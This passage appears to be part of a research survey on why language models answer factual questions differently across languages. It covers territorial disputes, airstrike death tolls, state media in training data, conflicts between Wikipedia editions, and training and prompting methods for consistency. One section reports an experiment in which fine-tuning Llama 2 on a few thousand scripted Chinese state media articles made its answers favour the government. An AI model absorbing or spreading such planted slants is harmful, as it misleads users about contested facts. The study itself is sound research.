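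A researcher can distinguish this case from failed transfer by checking whether the divergent answer matches a common claim in that language's sources. Suppose a model gives an airstrike's death toll as 12 in Arabic and 5 in Hebrew. If most Hebrew news reports gave 5, the model's answer probably came from them. If they gave 12, or didn't cover the strike, the 5 came from somewhere else, such as a guess or a report about another strike.

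This test works best when many answers are possible. With only two options, a model that guesses will match a given side's sources half the time. The test also requires the model's training sources, for which researchers substitute Wikipedia, news archives and open collections of web text. A stronger version adds a claim to a model's training text and checks whether the model's answers change.

### Gaps and contradictions between Wikipedia editions

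A different group of volunteers writes each language edition of Wikipedia, so articles on the same subject are often not translations of one another. *Where's Waldo?* (Ki, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes knowledge gaps, where one edition has a fact that another lacks, from knowledge conflicts, where two editions contradict each other.

Ki and colleagues list about 5.8 million articles for English Wikipedia and 64,000 for Bengali, a ratio of 90 to 1. Even so, the English edition lacks some facts that other editions include. Ki and colleagues searched edits made since 2020 to French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Bengali articles, and found about 4,800 that added a fact still missing from the English article on the same subject. They sampled the edit history and filtered the results strictly, so the count is evidence that gaps are plentiful but not a measure of what share of facts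 is missing.

Contradictions are harder to count. Ki and colleagues cite several studies that found factual and narrative inconsistencies between editions, including a 2024 study by Samir and colleagues of how Wikipedia portrays LGBT people. For their own benchmark, however, they had a language model write the contradictions, which gave them control over the content but does not show how often real editions contradict each other.

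### Territorial disputes

Countries that claim the same territory often speak different languages, so their sources are likely to disagree. Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2023), in *This Land is {Your, My} Land*, built a test called BorderLines from English Wikipedia's list of territorial disputes. It covers 251 territories, with questions such as whether Ceuta is a territory of Spain or Morocco. Each question appears in English and in the main language of every claimant, 49 languages in all.

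For 161 of the territories, the list names a single country in control. Li and colleagues measured how often a model named that country when they asked in its own language (C) and in the languages of the other claimants (N):

bias = (C − N) / N

A model that gives the same answer in every language scores 0. For a model that always sides with the language of the question, N is zero and the bias has no upper limit. The table gives results for a March 2023 version of GPT-4.

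| Instruction to GPT-4 | Names the controlling country in its own language (%) | Names it in other claimants' languages (%) | Bias (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the most likely country | 76.9 | 63.2 | 22 |
| Answer as a UN peacekeeper | 74.6 | 67.7 | 10 |
| Answer as a citizen of the claimant | 80.6 | 60.3 | 34 |

With the plain instruction, the language of the question changed the result by about 14 points. A model that repeated each country's own claim would have scored 100% in one language and 0% in the other, so GPT-4 was far from doing that. It usually named the controlling country even when asked in a rival's language. Across all 251 territories, its answers in two languages matched 71% of the time, compared with 44% for random guesses.

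Li and colleagues did not compare the answers with texts in each language, but they describe some individual disputes. In GPT-4's answers, Crimea belonged to Russia when the question was in Russian and to Ukraine when it was in Ukrainian. Each answer matches a common claim. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which introduces a dataset of 118 million state media articles, reports that Russian and Ukrainian state media take opposing positions on Crimea.

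The Golan Heights are an exception to this pattern. Most countries recognise the area as Syrian, but Israel controls it, and GPT-4 named Israel in both Hebrew and Arabic. Telling the model to answer as a UN peacekeeper halved the average bias, but here it created a disagreement, because the model still named Israel in Hebrew and switched to Syria in Arabic.

The design probably made GPT-4 look more inconsistent than it would be in conversation. The instructions required it to pick one country, so it could not answer that the territory was disputed. "A territory of" is also ambiguous, since it can refer to the country that governs a place or the one with the lawful claim. Russia has governed Crimea since 2014, while most countries consider it part of Ukraine. GPT-4 mentioned the international position in both languages, so its two full replies had more in common than the one-word answers suggest.

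### Casualty figures

Death tolls suit the source test better than borders do, because a model is unlikely to match a reported number by chance. Steinert and Kazenwadel asked GPT-3.5 how many people were killed in each of 50 Israeli airstrikes on Palestinian targets and 50 Turkish airstrikes on Kurdish targets (*How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, 2025). They took the strikes from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), which records individual violent events, and asked about each one 50 times in the attacker's language and 50 times in the language of the targeted group.

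GPT-3.5's death estimates were 34% lower in Hebrew than in Arabic and 33% lower in Turkish than in Kurdish, with uncertainties of 11 and 12 points. The model was also more likely to evade the question in the attacker's language, by denying that the strike had happened or describing a different event. It gave 50 evasive answers in Hebrew compared with 7 in Arabic, and 52 in Turkish compared with none in Kurdish. Counting these answers as zero deaths would raise the average difference to more than 50%.

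To check whether the model repeats what each side's press reported, Steinert and Kazenwadel looked up Arabic news reports from the day of each Israeli strike and the three days after it. The death tolls in these reports matched those of the UCDP, which relies largely on international media. GPT-3.5 gave significantly higher figures than the Arabic press, whether asked in Arabic or Hebrew.

The Arabic answers therefore fail the source test. Steinert and Kazenwadel think that GPT-3.5 couldn't connect a particular strike with its death toll, so it gave figures from deadlier, better-known attacks or running totals for a whole conflict. Similarly, when asked in Turkish about Turkish strikes on Kurdish targets, GPT-3.5 often described the killing of 13 Turks in a cave in 2021. Which attacks are well known may still depend on the language, so the sources could influence the error even if none of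 them reports the wrong figure for the strike in question.

The evasive answers in Turkish fit the sources better. Steinert and Kazenwadel found a death toll in Turkish news reports for only one of the 50 Turkish strikes. But the missing tolls are a gap in the sources, not a competing claim, so the evasive answers resemble failed transfer more than faithful reporting. Their news archive had no Hebrew or Kurdish sources, so they could not fully compare the two sides in either conflict.

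They also asked GPT-4 about ten of the strikes from each conflict, and its estimates were again higher in the languages of the targeted groups. Twenty strikes are too few to show whether the difference had shrunk, and both models are now old.

### State media in the training data

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, provide the strongest evidence that training sources cause models' answers to diverge, because they studied the training text as well as the answers. They collected about 730,000 Chinese news articles that the government had scripted or an official app had distributed. They then searched for long passages from these articles in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models.

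About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total, which is 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the topic. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most of this text came from copies elsewhere. Commercial models were probably trained on it too. When Waight and colleagues gave them the first ten words of distinctive state media phrases, the models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases.

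To test whether such text changes a model's answers, they trained Llama 2 13B further on Chinese documents. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Training on other state-controlled news or ordinary web text had weaker effects. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country, while the one trained on 64,000 ordinary web pages answered that it is an autocracy.

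The effect spread to other languages, most strongly to traditional Chinese, then Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean. It was stronger in the languages that share more tokens with simplified Chinese, which agrees with the experiments on shared tokens by Gaber and colleagues.

One of the paper's reviewers objected that a small model trained almost entirely on propaganda can't represent a commercial model, whose training data mixes propaganda with neutral and critical text. Waight and colleagues replied that scripted text makes up a large share of Chinese web pages on sensitive topics. They accept that the experiment can't reproduce commercial training, and supplement it with tests of commercial models.

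In one of these tests, nine people compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions about China in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75% of the time. For questions on other subjects, they chose the Chinese answer about half the time. When a language model judged the answers about China, it chose the Chinese one 69% of the time for Claude Sonnet, 73% for GPT-3.5, 84% for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude Opus, so the larger model from each company showed a bigger difference. Chinese text may be more favourable to China than English text is even without state control, so this comparison can't show how much of the difference state control causes.

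Waight and colleagues then tested 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its language. Where the press was less free, answers in the local language tended to be more favourable to the government than answers in English. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US based LLMs* describes a later audit of 38 countries with GPT-5.5 that found the same pattern, so the effect isn't confined to older models.

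These comparisons mostly measure how favourable an answer is, which is closer to tone than to fact, and a favourable answer can be accurate. They show that the sources in a language can influence a model's answers in that language, but not how often this changes the answer to a factual question.

Developers can respond by filtering the training text. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes extra filtering of Russian-language data on topics where Russian law punishes dissent. Its developers argue that these texts present a single view because the law suppresses the alternatives, not because Russian speakers agree. Losing text to filtering is a bigger problem in languages that have little of it. According to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, state media account for up to 17.8% of web data in Uyghur.

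### When the model searches the web

A model that searches the web can run into the same disagreement. The search may return mostly pages in the language of the question, and the model may favour those pages even when it also has pages in other languages.

Paywalls also affect which pages a search can reach. *AI Amplified Narratives* (2026), a report from the US think tank FDD, finds that chatbots often send users to state media because these sites are free, while many major Western outlets have paywalls and block AI companies' crawlers. This applies to questions in any language, and it gives state media an advantage wherever independent outlets charge for access.

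*Where's Waldo?* tests the second point, so it concerns supplied documents rather than parametric knowledge. To keep models from answering from memory, Ki and colleagues used only facts dated after each model's knowledge cutoff and dropped any question the model could answer without documents in either language. On average, about 24% of the benchmark's 12,000 question pairs remained.

Each model received two Wikipedia articles on the same subject, one in English and one in French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali. In the gap condition, only the non-English article contained the answer. In the conflict condition, a language model had edited the English article to give a different answer, such as another name, date or number. The two versions of each question came with the same articles and differed only in language.

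When the English article merely lacked the fact, the five larger models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gave the right answer about equally often in both languages. Three models with 8 billion parameters scored 12 to 18 points lower on questions in English.

When the articles conflicted, all eight models favoured the one in the language of the question. On average, they gave the original fact 55.7 percentage points more often when asked in the language of the article that contained it, so in more than half of cases, translating the question changed whether a model gave that fact.

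Ki and colleagues then swapped the facts, putting the original in the English article and the altered one in the other article. The preference reversed, which rules out a general distrust of English or of the altered text. The table shows how often five of the models gave the original fact.

| Model | Question in the other language (%) | Question in English (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.0 | 86.3 |
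| GPT-4o | 15.6 | 67.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5 | 72.6 |
| Grok 4.3 | 27.1 | 80.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.4 | 76.5 |

GPT-5.5, released in 2026, shows nearly the same preference as the much older GPT-4o, so general progress hasn't removed it. Ki and colleagues say that *Faux Polyglot*, a 2025 study by Sharma, Murray and Xiao, also examined conflicts between languages, but with fictional documents. The conflicts in Ki and colleagues' study are still artificial, since one version of each fact is invented. The two articles also look equally authoritative, whereas real search results vary widely in quality.

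They tried two remedies on the three small models. Switching off the eight attention heads most closely linked to the preference narrowed the gap by only 4.8 points on average, compared with about 2 points or less for random heads. Training the models to give the original fact in English worked much better, reducing Llama's gap from 63.0 points to 1.5 in the version with the largest effect.

That training requires someone to know which version is true. It also teaches the model to give the same version in both languages without telling the user that the sources conflict.

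### What a good answer would be

Most measures of consistency count any difference between a model's answers in different languages as an error. When sources disagree, some researchers want the model to give the same answer in every language, while others want it to report the disagreement. For some questions, the best answer follows local practice.

For a settled fact, one answer is clearly right. The UCDP records a Turkish airstrike on Midyat on 8 August 2015. If a model says in Turkish that the strike didn't happen, its answer is wrong even if no Turkish newspaper reported it, because the user asked about the strike and not about its coverage.

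People may disagree in good faith about how many people a strike killed, since journalists often can't reach the site and witnesses see different things. Suppose credible reports of one strike range from 8 to 14 deaths. A model that gives 8 in Turkish and 14 in Kurdish repeats a figure from a real source each time, but leaves both users with a false impression of certainty. A model that gives 11 in both languages is consistent but leaves the same false impression. It would be better to give the range, and who reported each figure, in both languages.

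The UCDP does something similar by recording a low, a best and a high estimate for each event. However, a narrow range can mean that few people were able to count the deaths. In an analysis of 293,658 events, *The underreported death toll of wars* (2024) notes that 76% had only one estimate from a trusted source, so all three numbers were the same.

Ki and colleagues favour reporting the disagreement when the available evidence can't resolve it. Li and colleagues accept that users may want answers suited to their cultural norms, but object to giving people different facts about a territory depending on the language they use. These positions are compatible, since a model can report the same dispute in every language.

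The main argument against reporting disagreement is that it can make a weak claim look respectable. The number of texts that repeat a claim is a poor guide to how well it is supported. Millions of web pages, for example, match Chinese state media. A model that gave every common claim equal space would favour whoever published the most. Avoiding this requires judging how independent and reliable the sources are, and people will dispute those judgements too.

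Making answers uniform doesn't avoid this problem. Waight and colleagues point out that a developer could remove the difference between languages by translating every question internally, but that this would hide the symptom and leave the influence of powerful institutions in place. If the single answer came mainly from English sources, their mistakes and omissions would reach users in every language.

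When a question doesn't name a place, the right answer can depend on local convention. Vaccine schedules differ between countries, so a parent who asks when a baby should have a particular vaccine needs the schedule for the country where the baby lives. In a smaller study of 41 vaccine schedules, Waight and colleagues asked models in each country's language for the official timings. They concluded that public health messages also influence models, and that it matters how exclusively a language is tied to one country.

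But language doesn't reliably show where someone lives. A question in Spanish may come from Spain, Mexico or the United States, so the model should ask which country the user means or say which one it has assumed. Once the question names the country, the answer should be the same in every language.

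## Training models to agree across languages

When a question has one right answer, developers can try to use training to remove disagreement between languages. They could aim for the same answer in every language, the right answer in every language, or internal representations that all languages share. Progress on one of these aims does not necessarily bring progress on the others. A model can give the same wrong answer in every language, or use the same layers for two languages and still answer differently in each. A model that learns a hundred new facts in German and a different hundred in Hindi becomes more accurate in both, but its answers to those questions still differ between the two languages.

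### What ordinary multilingual training achieves

Most multilingual training doesn't explicitly aim for agreement across languages. Developers add text in more languages and the model learns to predict it. In *Multilingual Pretraining and Instruction Tuning Improve Cross-Lingual Knowledge Alignment, But Only Shallowly*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested whether models trained this way carry facts from one language to another. They taught models about 400 invented places, each on one of 20 invented continents. The models learned every place's continent in English, and the names of all the places and continents in a second language. Tempest Hollow, for example, is Sturmhain in German. The models learned the continents of only half the places in the second language, and were then tested on the other half.

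The models had all the information they needed to answer, but LLaMA 2-Chat 13B carried over only 8% to 12% of the facts it knew in English into German, French, Italian and Polish, after subtracting the 5% expected from guessing. It carried over almost none into Russian, Arabic, Hebrew, Japanese or Chinese.

Gao and colleagues also compared models trained on different amounts of Chinese text. The table's first three columns of figures show accuracy on real facts, scaled so that 0 is guessing and 100 is ChatGPT's 2023 score in English.

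| Model | Chinese text in training | English | Chinese | Eight other languages | Invented facts carried over to Chinese (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | Very little | 79 | 7 | 42 | 0.0 |
| Chinese-LLaMA | Added afterwards | 44 | 13 | 15 | 2.0 |
| LLaMA 2 | Mixed in from the start | 92 | 40 | 56 | 1.5 |
| Chinese-LLaMA 2 | Both | 80 | 46 | 44 | 0.5 |

Adding Chinese text after the initial training improved scores in Chinese but lowered them in every other language. LLaMA 2, which had Chinese text mixed in from the start, scored better in all languages, but it is also a newer model trained on more text overall. Neither approach made invented facts carry over between languages, and neither did training the models to follow instructions in Chinese.

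LLaMA 2 correctly answered in English about 96% of the questions it answered correctly in Chinese. Gao and colleagues attribute this to facts that appear in the training text of both languages. The figure would be high anyway, because a model that gets most questions right in English will usually get right the ones it also answers correctly in Chinese.

Transfer was near zero partly because the test was hard, since the model had to translate both the place and the continent. When Gao and colleagues asked for founding years instead, transfer to German rose to 26%, but transfer to Chinese stayed at about 1%. Gaber and colleagues, among others, later tested models on invented and withheld facts and also found weak transfer between scripts in small models. Larger models do better, but no later study has shown that more multilingual text alone closes the gap.

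### Parallel and mixed-language text

Parallel text, which gives the same content in several languages, is a more direct way to connect them. *PolyFact* cites evidence that such text is an important source of multilingual ability in pretraining, then tests the effect of training finished models on more of it. The researchers trained two 7-billion-parameter models on about 235 million tokens, mostly from TED talk transcripts, with the same passages in up to 12 languages.

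The mainly English OLMo 2 gained 1.3 points of RankC on multiple-choice factual questions, and its accuracy hardly changed. Qwen 2.5, which had more multilingual training to begin with, lost 5.2 points of accuracy in high-resource languages and 2.7 in low-resource ones. Both models got much worse at answering questions without answer options. On KLAR, accuracy in languages covered by the training fell by 7.5 points for OLMo and 8.8 for Qwen.

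The researchers think training on the talks disrupted how the models write answers without erasing facts. That is plausible for OLMo, which could still pick the right option, but less so for Qwen, which lost accuracy on both kinds of question. Brief training on lecture transcripts also provides little evidence about the effect of using parallel text throughout pretraining.

Other methods work on individual words. Code-switching training replaces some words in a sentence with their translations, so the model learns to predict text that mixes languages. Word-alignment training teaches the model to identify which words correspond in a sentence and its translation. Ai and colleagues found that both made older XLM-R-type models considerably more consistent, especially for languages in non-Latin scripts. Word alignment relieved the bottleneck in the later layers the most. Instruction tuning helped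 mT5 slightly but did not help Llama 3.1 8B.

Their main test puts foreign names into English sentences. This favours code-switching, because the test closely resembles that method's training. They report that their findings also hold for fully translated sentences. They did not test either method on a model like a current chatbot, so it is unknown whether the gains would appear in one.

### Fine-tuning and direct consistency optimisation

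The simplest way to train on facts is supervised fine-tuning on translated questions. For each question, it minimises

loss = −Σ_ℓ log p(right answer in ℓ | question in ℓ)

The sum runs over the languages ℓ, and each term involves only one, so the model can reduce the loss by learning the answer separately in each language. *CrossIn* (2024) reported that fine-tuning on cross-lingual instructions improved both accuracy and consistency, but this early method depends on good translations, which some languages lack.

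Direct consistency optimisation (DCO) links the languages in the loss itself and needs no right answers. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, start from the probabilities p₀ that the original model gives to each candidate answer. Let x be a question in one language and y a candidate answer, and let x′ and y′ be their translations. If each phrase has exactly one translation, the loss for x is

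loss = Σ_y | z(y | x) − log p₀(y | x) − β × log p₀(y′ | x′) |

Here z is the score that the new model gives to the answer, and β sets how much the other language counts. Training adds the same loss for questions in the second language, with its own β. The loss is lowest when

p(y | x) ∝ p₀(y | x) × p₀(y′ | x′)^β

With β = 1 in both directions, the new model multiplies each answer's two original probabilities and rescales the products to add up to 1. Suppose the question about Brad Pitt's German voice has only two candidate answers. The table shows the probability of the right one, Tobias Meister.

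| Original model, German | Original model, Hindi | Ideal result of training, both languages |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 73% |
| 60% | 10% | 14% |

In the first row, training replaces the wrong Hindi answer with the right German one. In the second row, the model was more confident in its wrong Hindi answer than in its right German answer, so training makes it wrong in both languages.

DCO therefore improves accuracy only if models tend to be more confident when they are right. Liu and colleagues checked this for Qwen2.5-14B on academic multiple-choice questions. The entropy of its answers, which measures how widely the model spreads probability over the options, averaged 0.41 when it was right and 0.98 when it was wrong.

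They then trained several models in 12 languages at once and compared DCO with three other methods. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) teaches a model to prefer the right answer to a wrong one. CALM does the same, but treats the most common answer across languages as right. The table gives changes in percentage points.

| Method | Uses right answers | Qwen2.5-14B, RankC | Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy outside English | Llama 3.1 8B, RankC | Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy outside English |
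|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 68.6 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 45.8 |
| Fine-tuning | Yes | +0.6 | +6.7 | +4.3 | +5.9 |
| DPO | Yes | +12.3 | +13.9 | +10.1 | +8.8 |
| CALM | No | +4.2 | +4.1 | +3.0 | −5.0 |
| DCO | No | +10.6 | +9.6 | +9.4 | +7.6 |

Fine-tuning made Qwen more accurate but hardly more consistent. DCO came close to DPO without using any right answers.

Some of these gains may come from the question format. After training on 390 microeconomics questions without answers, Qwen2.5-14B was 12.4 points more accurate on college mathematics in languages other than English. Those questions can't have taught it mathematics, so the training probably made the model better at using what it already knew, or at choosing between four lettered options.

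DCO also worked well on factual questions when Liu and colleagues trained on English and one other language at a time, raising Qwen2.5-14B's RankC on BMLAMA from 41.9% to 57.3%. *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) also trains models both on English with one other language and on all languages together, and describes joint training as closer to how developers build multilingual models.

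### A reward pooled across languages

Reinforcement learning lets the model write its own answers and then rewards the good ones, so it trains the model to produce an answer as well as to rank options. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common version, the model makes several attempts at each question, and training makes the better ones more likely:

advantage = (reward of the attempt − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

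In *PolyFact*, the model makes eight attempts at each question. Each attempt consists of 12 separate answers, one per language, whereas attempts are usually all in one language. A correct option earns 1 point, a wrong option 0, and an answer that isn't among the options −0.5. An attempt earns a bonus point if all 12 answers are right.

Here is an example with four attempts in three languages.

| Attempt | English | German | Hindi | Reward | Advantage |
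|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Right | Right | 3 + 1 = 4 | +1.57 |
| 2 | Right | Right | Wrong option | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | Right | Right | Not an option | 1.5 | −0.39 |
| 4 | Right | Wrong option | Not an option | 0.5 | −1.18 |

The average reward is 2 and the standard deviation is about 1.27. Training makes the answers in the first attempt more likely and those in the last two less likely. The English answer is the same in every attempt, so the increases and decreases in its probability cancel out, and the model learns mainly from the German and Hindi answers.

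With this formula, the model can learn nothing from a fact on which its languages always disagree. For example, if it is always right in English and German and always picks a wrong option in Hindi, every attempt earns 2 points and every advantage is zero. The researchers say that their method concentrates on inconsistent facts, but in this case that would be true only if training compared the rewards of individual answers instead of the totals. Their description could be read either way.

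Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2026), in *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models*, reward agreement without knowing the right answer. The reward for an answer y is

reward = log( (1/L) × Σ_k p_k(y) )

where p_k(y) is the share of the model's attempts in language k that end in y, and L is the number of languages. The more often an answer appears across all languages, the higher its reward. Training on 1,000 English mathematics problems, which the models translated themselves, raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-14B on a multilingual test from 55.2% to 76.9%.

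This method suits mathematics because a model can reach the same correct number by many routes, while its wrong answers tend to differ. Factual errors can be the same across languages. If a model answers a question about India correctly only in Hindi and gives the same famous but wrong name in ten other languages, the reward favours the wrong name. Elhady and colleagues did not test factual recall.

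### Four methods on the same facts

*PolyFact* compares fine-tuning, DCO, pooled GRPO and CM-Align, which uses the model's own English answers as the standard for the other languages. Its dataset has 58,807 Wikidata facts, 2,039 of them in the test set, in 12 languages, including Arabic, Bengali, Indonesian and Swahili. The facts cover 14 relations, such as who designed a building or where a person died. Gemma 3 27B wrote the questions, which have four options each. The researchers removed about two fifths of the original 100,113 facts, mostly because they were ambiguous or had faulty labels. Language models did most of the checking, and people reviewed samples.

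A model could have done well on an early version of the test without knowing the facts. Some names were the right answer to many questions, and always choosing the option that was most often right on other questions scored 70%. This strategy works equally well in every language, so a model that learned it would also have looked consistent. After the researchers replaced the wrong options, the strategy scored 29%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

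The table shows the original models' scores and the change after each kind of training, in percentage points. The scores for free answers come from KLAR questions without options, in seven languages used in training and ten others.

| Model and method | Accuracy, high-resource languages | RankC | Right in all 12 languages | Free answers, trained languages | Free answers, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
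| **OLMo 2 7B** | 46.7 | 57.3 | 1.7 | 24.6 | 13.3 |
| Fine-tuning | +4.1 | −0.6 | +0.1 | +1.3 | −0.3 |
| DCO | +0.9 | +5.9 | +4.7 | +6.3 | +4.0 |
| CM-Align | +3.1 | +1.6 | +2.6 | +11.8 | +8.9 |
| Pooled GRPO | +2.7 | −0.1 | +0.2 | +8.4 | +5.9 |
| **Qwen 2.5 7B** | 54.2 | 62.4 | 5.3 | 47.7 | 35.8 |
| Fine-tuning | +6.9 | +3.3 | +3.4 | +2.8 | +4.1 |
| DCO | +5.2 | +5.9 | +6.5 | −0.6 | +0.1 |
| CM-Align | +2.9 | +1.1 | +1.6 | +5.6 | +3.2 |
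| Pooled GRPO | +5.2 | +1.6 | +2.4 | +9.4 | +8.2 |

Fine-tuning gave the largest gain in accuracy on the kind of question used in training. It left consistency roughly unchanged in OLMo but raised it in Qwen, perhaps because Qwen already shared more across languages.

DCO gave the largest gains in consistency in both models, but it did not improve Qwen's free answers. DCO adjusts the probabilities of given candidate answers, which may not help when a model has to generate the answer itself. The gains also depended on the dataset. Training with DCO on PolyFact questions raised the two models' RankC on BMLAMA by 0.2 and 0.5 points, far less than Liu and colleagues gained by training on BMLAMA itself.

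For free answers, CM-Align worked best in OLMo, and pooled GRPO worked best in Qwen. English is a good standard for a model that knows far more in English than in any other language, but it is less useful for a model whose knowledge is less concentrated in English. Starting from the models trained on TED talks gave worse results. Fine-tuned Qwen, for example, scored 12.5 points lower on free answers in the trained languages than it did without the talks.

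Free-form answers can improve without better recall. Before GRPO training, OLMo often replied with random numbers, the word "what" or a mixture of languages, and the researchers say that most of the improvement came from fixing such replies. They also found cases of better recall or translation, such as giving the Spanish name "Londres" where the original model leaned towards "London". GRPO did not make OLMo more consistent on the PolyFact test, despite using a pooled reward.

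Shared representations did not reliably lead to agreement either. In OLMo, fine-tuning raised the overlap between the most important attention heads for German and those for French from 25% to 90%, but consistency stayed flat. GRPO increased the number of English-specific neurons by 38% and reduced the number of Bengali-specific neurons by 36%. The researchers interpret their results as greater sharing between languages, but a shift towards English would describe these counts equally well.

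### Agreement on the wrong answer

Training a model to give consistent answers can also make it repeat the same wrong answer across languages. *PolyFact* reports that after DCO, the share of facts for which OLMo gave the same wrong answer in all 12 languages rose from 1.5% to 4.1%. In Qwen, it rose from 1.7% to 3.0%. The share of facts answered correctly in all 12 languages grew by more in both models, so the net effect was favourable, but GRPO and fine-tuning did not increase shared errors.

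Training a strong language to agree with a weak one can also worsen the model's performance in the strong one. Liu and colleagues trained a model on English and Swahili with three settings of β, the parameter that determines which language is adjusted to match the other.

| Setting | RankC (%) | English accuracy (points) | Swahili accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 49.4 | – | – |
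| Equal weight | 59.2 | −4.8 | +2.3 |
| English follows Swahili | 59.5 | −11.7 | +0.2 |
| Swahili follows English | 56.6 | Stable | +4.2 |

A developer who chose the setting by RankC alone would have picked the least accurate one, because it had the highest consistency. Voting can also reduce accuracy. Liu and colleagues suspect that CALM lowered Llama's accuracy because near-random answers in weak languages corrupted the votes.

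Following English is the safe choice in this experiment because the questions come from an English test and the model is much better at English. But Hupkes and Bogoychev found that models tend to answer questions about local facts better in the local language. For those questions, training every language to follow English may be the wrong choice, because it would push some correct answers towards wrong ones.

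A version of this problem already occurs with names. Wikidata often lists a company or person under an English name even when another language has its own form. GRPO training rewarded OLMo for giving the listed name, and *PolyFact* reports that in languages such as French and Spanish, this training caused almost as many new cases of answering in English as it fixed. In those two languages, about three quarters of the answers that got worse were to questions about proper names.

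Liu and colleagues warn that strictly enforcing consistency could erase legitimate differences between answers that depend on cultural context. Their experiments don't measure this, and neither do those in *PolyFact*, because both use questions with the same right answer in every language. Testing the trained models on facts from single-language Wikipedia articles, in both the source language and English, would show whether they had lost local knowledge in learning to agree across languages.

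## Getting consistent answers without retraining

Most people who use a model can't retrain it. They can change the prompt, and anyone who runs an open model can also change its activations while it answers. Neither approach alters the weights, so both can only make better use of what the model has already learned.

### Translating the question into English

A common remedy is to use English as a pivot language. The model translates the question into English, answers it in English and translates the answer back. This helps if the model answers more accurately in English, but not if the translation garbles a name or the fact rarely appears in English text.

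Diskind and colleagues give an example of the second problem. They asked a model in Italian where Rubén Saúl Stiglitz, an Argentine lawyer, earned his law degree. When told to go through English, the model named the University of Buenos Aires, a reasonable but incorrect guess. When allowed to choose a language, it picked Spanish and correctly named the National University of La Plata.

A lighter version translates only the subject's name. In their study of name recognition, Liu and colleagues tested two prompts, SubSub and SubInj, that put the subject's English name into a question in another language. They report substantial gains in both accuracy and consistency, and their analysis suggests that the English name helps the model connect the question to its stored knowledge of the subject. However, they used KLAR, which relies heavily on well-known geography. An English name should help less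 with topics covered mostly in Hindi.

### Letting the model choose a language

Diskind and colleagues compared several such strategies on six models: Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen 3 235B and Grok 4.1 Fast. They used ECLeKTic for local facts and about 18,000 questions from CLIKE for facts that Wikipedia covers in every language tested. They wrote each prompt, including any instruction to translate, in the language of the question to avoid mixing languages in the prompt.

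The best single-attempt strategy on ECLeKTic starts by having the model reason about where the fact comes from. The model then names the language most likely to contain the information, translates the question into that language, answers it and translates the answer back. The table shows accuracy for this and other strategies. Those in the last three rows combine the answers from several separate attempts.

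| Strategy | Attempts | ECLeKTic (%) | CLIKE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 1 | 38.4 | 54.6 |
| Reason in the question's language | 1 | 44.6 | 62.1 |
| Go through English | 1 | 47.6 | 66.2 |
| Go through the source language, named in the prompt | 1 | 51.0 | – |
| Consider the fact's origin, then choose | 1 | 53.1 | 70.4 |
| Reason in the question's language | 13 | 50.6 | 61.2 |
| Try each of a fixed set of languages | One per language | 54.0 | 72.3 |
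| Consider the fact's origin, then choose | 13 | 59.3 | 75.0 |

All six models improved, but the margins of error suggest that these detailed figures come from just one of them.

On ECLeKTic, reasoning in the question's language added 6 points, going through English added 9, and considering the fact's origin added 15. Considering the origin takes about as much compute as reasoning in the question's language, so longer replies alone can't explain its advantage. A single attempt that considered the origin was also more accurate than 13 attempts in the question's language, and used a fraction of the compute.

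Accuracy also improved on questions asked in English. Going through English left it at 44.5%, since the questions were already in English, but reasoning in English raised it to 49.2% and considering the fact's origin raised it to 56.2%.

Considering the origin helped only with local facts. A model that chose a language without this step did just as well on CLIKE (70.6%) but scored about 50% on ECLeKTic.

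Surprisingly, the model did better when it identified the source language itself (53.1%) than when the prompt named it (51.0%). This may be because identifying a fact's origin also brings up related information, or because the only language with a Wikipedia article isn't always the one in which the model recalls the fact best. The difference is small, however, and it was reversed for questions in Japanese, with 54.9% when the prompt named the language and 50.3% when the model chose it.

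Using several languages within one reply did not help. In 99% of cases, the model repeated the answer it gave in the first language it switched to. Separate attempts work better because a mistake in one doesn't influence the others.

These gains may be smaller in models that think before they answer. Diskind and colleagues turned off Gemini 2.5 Flash's built-in thinking to analyse its full output. Bajpai and colleagues found that turning thinking on raised the same model's accuracy in ECLeKTic's target languages by 15 points. Nobody has shown how much the choice of language adds to the gain from thinking.

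### How much hidden knowledge is there?

The right answer often appears among the attempts even when the system doesn't select it. On ECLeKTic, at least one of the 13 origin-based attempts is right for 81.7% of questions, while the combined answer is right for 59.3%. Diskind and colleagues conclude that selecting the right answer is now the main difficulty. When the model tried each of a fixed set of languages, they found a difference of less than a point between majority voting and a method that can pick an answer given by only a few attempts.

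They also warn that such upper bounds can be too optimistic. A model that guesses at random among ten possible years has a 75% chance of naming the right one at least once in 13 attempts, since 1 − 0.9¹³ ≈ 0.75. The best check is to make all 13 attempts in the same language, which gives an upper bound of 71.6%. Repeated attempts in the question's own language can therefore produce about three quarters of the apparent gain over a direct answer. Some of that comes from knowledge the model retrieves only occasionally, and some comes from lucky guesses.

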